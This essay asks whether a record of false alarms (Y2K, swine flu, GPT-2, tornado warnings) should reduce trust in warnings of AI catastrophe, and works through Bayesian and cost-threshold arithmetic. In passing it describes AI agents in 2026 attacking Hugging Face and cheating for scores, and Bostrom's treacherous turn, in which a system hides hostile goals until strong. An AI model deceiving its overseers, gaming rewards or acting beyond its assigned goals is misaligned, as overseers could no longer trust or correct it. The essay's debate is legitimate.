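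The quiet New Year could mean that there had never been much danger, or that the repairs had removed it. Under what is called the prevention paradox, a warning that people heed in time looks afterwards like a false alarm. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, maintained that without the work of the final two years "the world as we knew it would end", and the lack of trouble could not prove him wrong. Quiggin (2005) points out in *The Y2K scare* that this protected everyone who had ordered repairs from blame, since they could credit the repairs for the quiet. An official who had advised waiting would have been blamed for any failure. So hardly anyone inside the organisations making repairs had a reason to question the spending.

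One way round the paradox is to compare those who prepared with those who did not. Quiggin, an Australian economist, notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Italy repaired only critical systems. It had no more trouble than Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. Small firms and schools that had done nothing also reopened with few problems. Consultants had also expected about a third of all failures to occur in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, but no critical system failed that year.

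Defenders of the repairs have two replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that Russia, eastern Europe and the developing countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin calls this argument absurd when applied to Italy, and adds that countries with older software should have suffered more. The Conversation gives a stronger reply, which is that software makers sent their corrections worldwide, so those who did not prepare benefited from the work of those who did. This does not explain why so little went wrong with the lifts, production lines and other equipment that consultants had wanted people to check one by one.

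The shared Y2K corrections probably mattered a good deal, and much of the checking was probably a waste. Quiggin would have kept a vigorous programme for the most critical systems and fixed the rest when they failed. It is still uncertain how much damage the repairs prevented, partly because few people tried to find out. A National Academies report on the US Air Force's preparations found "surprisingly little analysis" from after 1 January 2000.

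The comparison with AI does not hold for Quiggin's remedy of fixing things when they fail. That remedy is cheap and sensible as long as people survive the failure and can still make repairs, and doomers think that with superintelligence they could not. If one country's mistake killed everybody, nobody could compare countries that had prepared with countries that had not. The Y2K engineers also knew what the fault was and how to repair it, but nobody has that knowledge about aligning a superintelligence.

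### What a run of harmless cases can prove

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how a run of identical results should affect the probability of the next one. Suppose that every new technology has the same unknown chance p of causing a catastrophe, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the outset. The probability of n harmless technologies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each harmless case makes high values of p less plausible. Averaging p over all its possible values, weighted by their updated plausibility, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next technology is catastrophic.

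After ten harmless cases, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/12, or about 8 percent, that the next one will be harmful. The chance falls to 1 percent only after 98 harmless cases. So a critic who applies the rule to ten old scares ends up close to Hubinger's estimate. The rule also works for years. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the chance that someone will is about 1.2 percent for the coming year and about 11 percent for the coming decade.

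These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. With no cases, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, which is far too high for something like a new kind of kettle. A common alternative from the statistician Harold Jeffreys gives 4.5 percent after ten cases, compared with 8 percent under Laplace's rule. A sceptic may reasonably start much lower than either, but then most of their confidence comes from their opinion of AI and very little from the ten scares.

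The result also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison. If it contains every invention anyone ever worried about, there are hundreds of harmless cases and the estimated chance of disaster is tiny. If it contains only technologies that leading experts in the field said could end civilisation, there may be two or three cases, and Laplace's rule gives 25 or 20 percent. Doomers often prefer cases in which a more intelligent species met a less intelligent one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas now survive only if humans let them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier predicted apocalypses. Nuclear war and global warming are still dangers, so it is too early to count them as harmless.

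On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander responded to a long thread which pointed out that people had once feared coffee. He argues that a hand-picked example like this proves almost nothing about AI, because everybody already knew that some fears were groundless. Critics would have to show that false scares outnumber dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but one expert's mistake does not show that superintelligence is possible.

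Evidence about extinction also suffers from survivor bias. Nobody can look back on human extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find none, however dangerous the past was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after a large firing squad has shot at him. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

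If Leslie is right, survival does count against people who predicted extinction, and it counts more the more confident they were. Bertrand Russell gave humanity a 25 percent chance of lasting until 2000. Someone who thought the danger negligible gave it nearly 100 percent, about four times the probability Russell gave to what happened. Hubinger's estimate leaves about a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade, so survival would hardly count against him. Mueller jokes that in ten years the alarmists will be able to boast that they were 90 percent right. His complaint is fair, because nobody will live to see an outcome that clearly settles the matter.

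Survivors can still count smaller catastrophes. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, several should have killed a tenth of humanity, and none has. This is probably the best evidence for the induction. It applies to technologies that do small damage before great damage, such as reactors and chemicals. Doomers fear that a superintelligence would behave well until it was sure of winning, in which case there might be no smaller disaster first. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that there may be some warning with AI, but they also make it harder to call the fear groundless.

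### Alarms that critics called false

The European Environment Agency's first report on early warnings, in 2001, covered only dangers that governments had been slow to act on. Its editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and found 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. They classed four of these as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later research had shown, with at least 67 percent confidence, that it did not exist.

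| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

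The result depends largely on how a false positive is defined. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published it earlier in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the paper labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, complained on the Cambridge Network website that a scare could not count as false unless a government had acted on it. The complaint is fair, because the vaccine scare was false in any ordinary sense and led many British parents to refuse the injection for their children.

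A more generous count would treat all 11 unregulated alarms as false, making 15 false alarms against 28 real risks, with the other cases left out. Real risks would still outnumber false alarms by nearly two to one, even though the list was compiled from critics who were looking for false alarms. This is a good reason to check any list of past scares, including those now used against AI, before drawing conclusions from it.

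The study cannot show how often warnings like those about AI come true. It mostly covers chemicals, foods and diseases, which scientists could test on animals or study in patients, and none of its four false alarms was about extinction. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with harms that arrive without a warning or after people ignored one. They may be right, but they did not count those harms.

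The source of a warning may also matter. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University on 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971, old enough that the science has settled in many of them. Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Hinton has the standing of the scientists in Mazur's more reliable group. But when he discusses extinction, he is making a judgement about the future and has no experimental result to report.

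One of the four false alarms was itself a prediction based on past cases. Early in 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic, so President Ford set out to vaccinate the entire country. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. A British team had already given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and had concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. Though small, that trial was a better guide to this virus than the history of earlier strains.

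## The boy who cried wolf and the arithmetic of false alarms

Critics also say that warnings about AI now have a bad record of their own. In December 2024, while moderating a panel of AI experts, DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), the *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". He used "crying wolf" in its looser sense, which does not imply lying.

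Marcus shares the worry in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who finds doomers' forecasts "nearly without exception, wrong". Marcus fears that nobody will listen when artificial general intelligence (AGI) does arrive. AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

### The usual exhibits

The oldest example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 while holding back the full version. Headlines said the company thought it too dangerous to release. OpenAI said it was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, and did not mention extinction. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. So this was a false alarm about GPT-2, though it did little harm. People have since used better models for all three purposes.

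In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies carried on and went well past GPT-4 without catastrophe, which is some evidence that the letter's threshold was too low. But the signatories had not predicted a catastrophe by any particular date. They asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and wanted time to agree on safety rules.

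Proposals to regulate models above a certain amount of computing power are better evidence for the charge. In 2023 The Future Society, another non-profit, suggested strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, on the grounds that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted outside audits, and a halt to any model that its developer could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already given away a model above the lower limit, Llama 2, and no catastrophe followed. The Future Society had said only that such models could be dangerous, so this was not a failed forecast, but the lower limit was a poor guess about where the danger might begin.

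### Looking for failed predictions

In late 2024 a writer who shares the doomers' concerns asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. She received none that met her standard, and the articles and posts she had seen accusing safety advocates of crying wolf didn't cite any either. The closest was a claim, which she could not verify, that the protest group StopAI had once said any model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction.

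This was a weak test because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of her followers agreed with her, and she judged the replies herself by a standard she admitted was high. But she also thinks it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years at most. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay from 2025, proposes that doomers seriously reconsider their focus if 2028 feels much like 2025. Setting such conditions in advance is useful because it gives critics a way to win the argument.

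IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* preserves an online comment by Musk that later disappeared. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most", and added that he was not crying wolf. The technology writer Byron Reese dates the comment to 2014, and the ten years ended in 2024 without a disaster. Musk spoke of a risk, not a certainty, but "at most" makes it hard to argue that he meant a later date.

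Another deadline passed in June 2025, two years after Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, said that AI could soon be behind advances that "kill many humans" (The Irish Times, *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, 2023). Clifford objected that headlines about the remark did not reflect his views (IET, *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*). No AI-designed weapon had killed many people by the deadline. But his remark was about what AI would be able to do, and around that time OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their newest models would help amateurs make biological weapons.

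Hinton's best-known forecast, made in 2023, is that AI will overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call it a failure before 2043.

### Forecasts with numbers

A fairer way to judge worried people is to ask them for many forecasts and score every one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did this for 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

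| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | 40% | 40.7% |
| Will OpenAI raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high"? | 30% likely | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
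| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters underestimated progress in hacking and thought the higher weapons rating unlikely, whereas habitual alarmists would have overestimated the dangerous abilities. They did overestimate how much the public would worry. But the survey covers only one year, and someone can be right about how capable AI becomes but wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

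*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is riskier for its authors because it puts dates on nearly everything, including the arrival of superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In its revised timeline, which also allows for slower growth in computing power, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

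They were grading their own predictions, but *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, checks the same predictions one by one against public evidence. The forecasting company FutureSearch, whose staff had found the scenario far-fetched, now says many of its details "seem scarily close to our reality". None of this tests the prediction of catastrophe, which was always for a later date.

Mock's "nearly without exception" is therefore too strong, at least for forecasts that anyone can check. Sceptics have also misjudged AI. In a draft from the summer of 2025, Marcus was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human help. The attack on Hugging Face came about a year later.

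### When an alarm is worth answering

Even a long list of false alarms would not show that the warnings were unjustified. Suppose that responding to an alarm costs C and prevents a loss of L. If the danger is real with probability p, responding saves p × L on average. Responding is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

If a wolf attack is 100 times as bad for the village as a wasted run up the hill, the villagers should run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent. At that threshold, they break even with 99 false alarms for every real wolf. A shepherd who waited until a wolf was more likely than not would be wrong less often but lose more sheep. The 1 percent threshold assumes that responding always works. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2 percent. If a pause in AI development would prevent nothing, no probability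 of disaster could justify it.

The title of Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) is a slogan for a similar rule: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks to miss as few as possible. Criminal courts do the reverse, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

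Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might end the species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

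Almost anyone's estimate except Marks's would put superintelligence over that limit. But Price's limit leaves out C. Airlines can meet the limit and still fly, but nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence would meet it. The precaution might deprive people of whatever the technology could have given them, including cures.

The obvious objection to Price is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the money. As L grows without limit, C/L shrinks towards zero, so anyone who follows the rule must pay every mugger who threatens a large enough harm. Price grants the point but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and that experts in the field are among those who claim them. This reply will not satisfy anyone who agrees with Ball that Hubinger's 10 percent had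 no basis.

The people who hear an alarm may also stand to lose more or less than the person who raises it. If a wolf would do the shepherd 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, but do his neighbours only 10 times as much, he should call when the chance of a wolf is 5 percent, and they should stay in bed until it reaches 10 percent. Extinction would kill the neighbours too, but precautions would still burden some people more than others. A company that has borrowed billions to build data centres has more to lose from a pause than most people, and so does a patient waiting for a drug that AI might discover.

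### How much trust a false alarm should cost

In a modern version of the fable, written to defend such warnings, the boy cries that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf. The villagers find nothing and call him an alarmist. Fewer come the second time and nobody comes the third, when a wolf eats them all. The moral is sound, but the villagers were unlucky, because with a 5 percent chance at each alarm, the chance of a wolf within the first three is only about 14 percent.

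The villagers were wrong to dismiss the boy after one false alarm, but they would also be wrong to ignore his record forever. Suppose they don't know whether his alarms come true 5 percent of the time, as he says, or only 0.1 percent of the time, because he is frightened of bushes. A false alarm is slightly more likely if the lower rate is the true one, so each false alarm is weak evidence for that rate.

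| False alarms in a row | Chance if 5% should come true | Chance if 0.1% should come true | Odds in favour of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99.5% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 36% | 98% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 60 | 5% | 94% | 20 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% | 150 to 1 |

If the villagers began by thinking the boy's figure of 5 percent and the alternative of 0.1 percent were equally likely to be right, then after 20 false alarms they would give the boy's figure a 27 percent chance. The chance of a wolf at the next alarm would be about 1.4 percent (27 percent of 5 percent plus 73 percent of 0.1 percent). That is above the 1 percent threshold, so they should still get up. After 30 false alarms, the chance falls just below the threshold, and they no longer need to.

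A confident warner loses trust much faster. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a disaster gives only a 10 percent chance that nothing will happen. If nothing does, that one failure favours the 0.1 percent view by about 10 to 1, a bigger shift than 40 of the boy's false alarms would produce. So it matters whether doomers gave probabilities or certainties, and critics who lump the two together judge them unfairly.

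This arithmetic doesn't apply to undated warnings such as Yudkowsky's, because a year without disaster doesn't count against them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare the idea that today's friendly models are hiding murderous goals to the idea that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Either could be true, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

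Barnett and colleagues have an interest here too, since their essay opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world, but their complaint is a good one. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but the difficulty is a reason not to be nearly certain of it, as Yudkowsky is. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after the essay, does not settle the dispute. Doomers see it as agents pursuing goals that nobody gave them, while Barnett and colleagues had already accepted that models would cheat to get a good score, and expect developers to correct such faults as they appear. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer the charge by saying in advance what behaviour from the next few generations of models would count against their view.

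### Why past safety may not last

The arithmetic so far treats every alarm as a warning about the same kind of danger. Scott Alexander objects to this in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who takes 100 mg of an untested drug against a doctor's advice and feels fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each warning concerned a larger dose than anyone had tried, so the first three were not failed predictions.

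Alexander thinks critics make the patient's mistake when they mock proposals to test each larger generation of AI models. But he thinks listeners should lose trust in someone who announces before each election that one party will end democracy, because nothing makes that danger rise from one election to the next. They should lose trust quickly if the predictions were confident.

The question is whether AI is more like the drug or the elections. Its power is rising, but its danger also depends on how well people can control it. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5, because developers released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. If control keeps up with power, each safe generation is evidence about the next. The drug analogy leaves this out, because giving smaller doses doesn't teach the doctor how to make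 a larger one safer.

In a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom describes how such evidence could mislead people. He imagines decades in which driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. He calls those who still object Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They have to contend with a history of alarmists "being repeatedly proven wrong". Then researchers test a far more capable system, find it cooperative and let it out. It had behaved well only while it was weak, and it turns on them in what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

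The passage shows that a long run of false alarms could come before a disaster, but it gives no reason to think a disaster is more likely. If a safe system and a treacherous one would behave equally well in tests, good behaviour is not evidence for either, and people must judge the danger on other grounds. Events also have not fully matched Bostrom's story, since the agents of 2026 misbehaved while they were still weak.

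### Whether people stop listening

The best evidence on how people do respond to false alarms, rather than how they should, comes from weather warnings. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher, after allowing for other differences. This is what we would expect if people had stopped taking shelter, but the study counted casualties and did not observe what people did.

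In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found a more comforting result. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they took protective action. This may be because most residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Survey answers are weaker evidence than deaths, so some loss of trust seems likely, but plainly many people go on responding to a system that is usually wrong.

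In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice, but telling them the probability of frost did, and it also improved their decisions. People who warn about AI may therefore be right to state a probability, such as 5 percent, provided it reaches the public. Clifford found that journalists often drop the qualifications from a warning.

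Everyone knows that tornadoes exist, and a false alarm in one county is often a near miss for the next, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Doomers may therefore lose their audience sooner than tornado forecasters do. Some people who see a real risk may also keep quiet for fear that their warning will be cited as a false alarm, as the one about GPT-2 has been.

### Hacking as a mixed case

Warnings about AI and hacking have already partly come true. Clifford said in 2023 that people could use AI to launch large-scale cyberattacks, and *AI 2027* predicted that models would be good hackers by late 2025. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the number of software vulnerabilities newly recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to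 AI. But the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

With twice as many flaws and the same 1.4 percent exploited, the number of exploited flaws doubles, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400, and attackers may not have got round to the newest ones. A sceptic can reply that no single flaw has become more likely to be exploited. Many of the entries also come from defenders who used AI to find a flaw so that its maker could repair it. The count of exploited flaws is a poor measure of damage in any case, since one flaw in a program that every bank uses could do more harm than the other 1,399.
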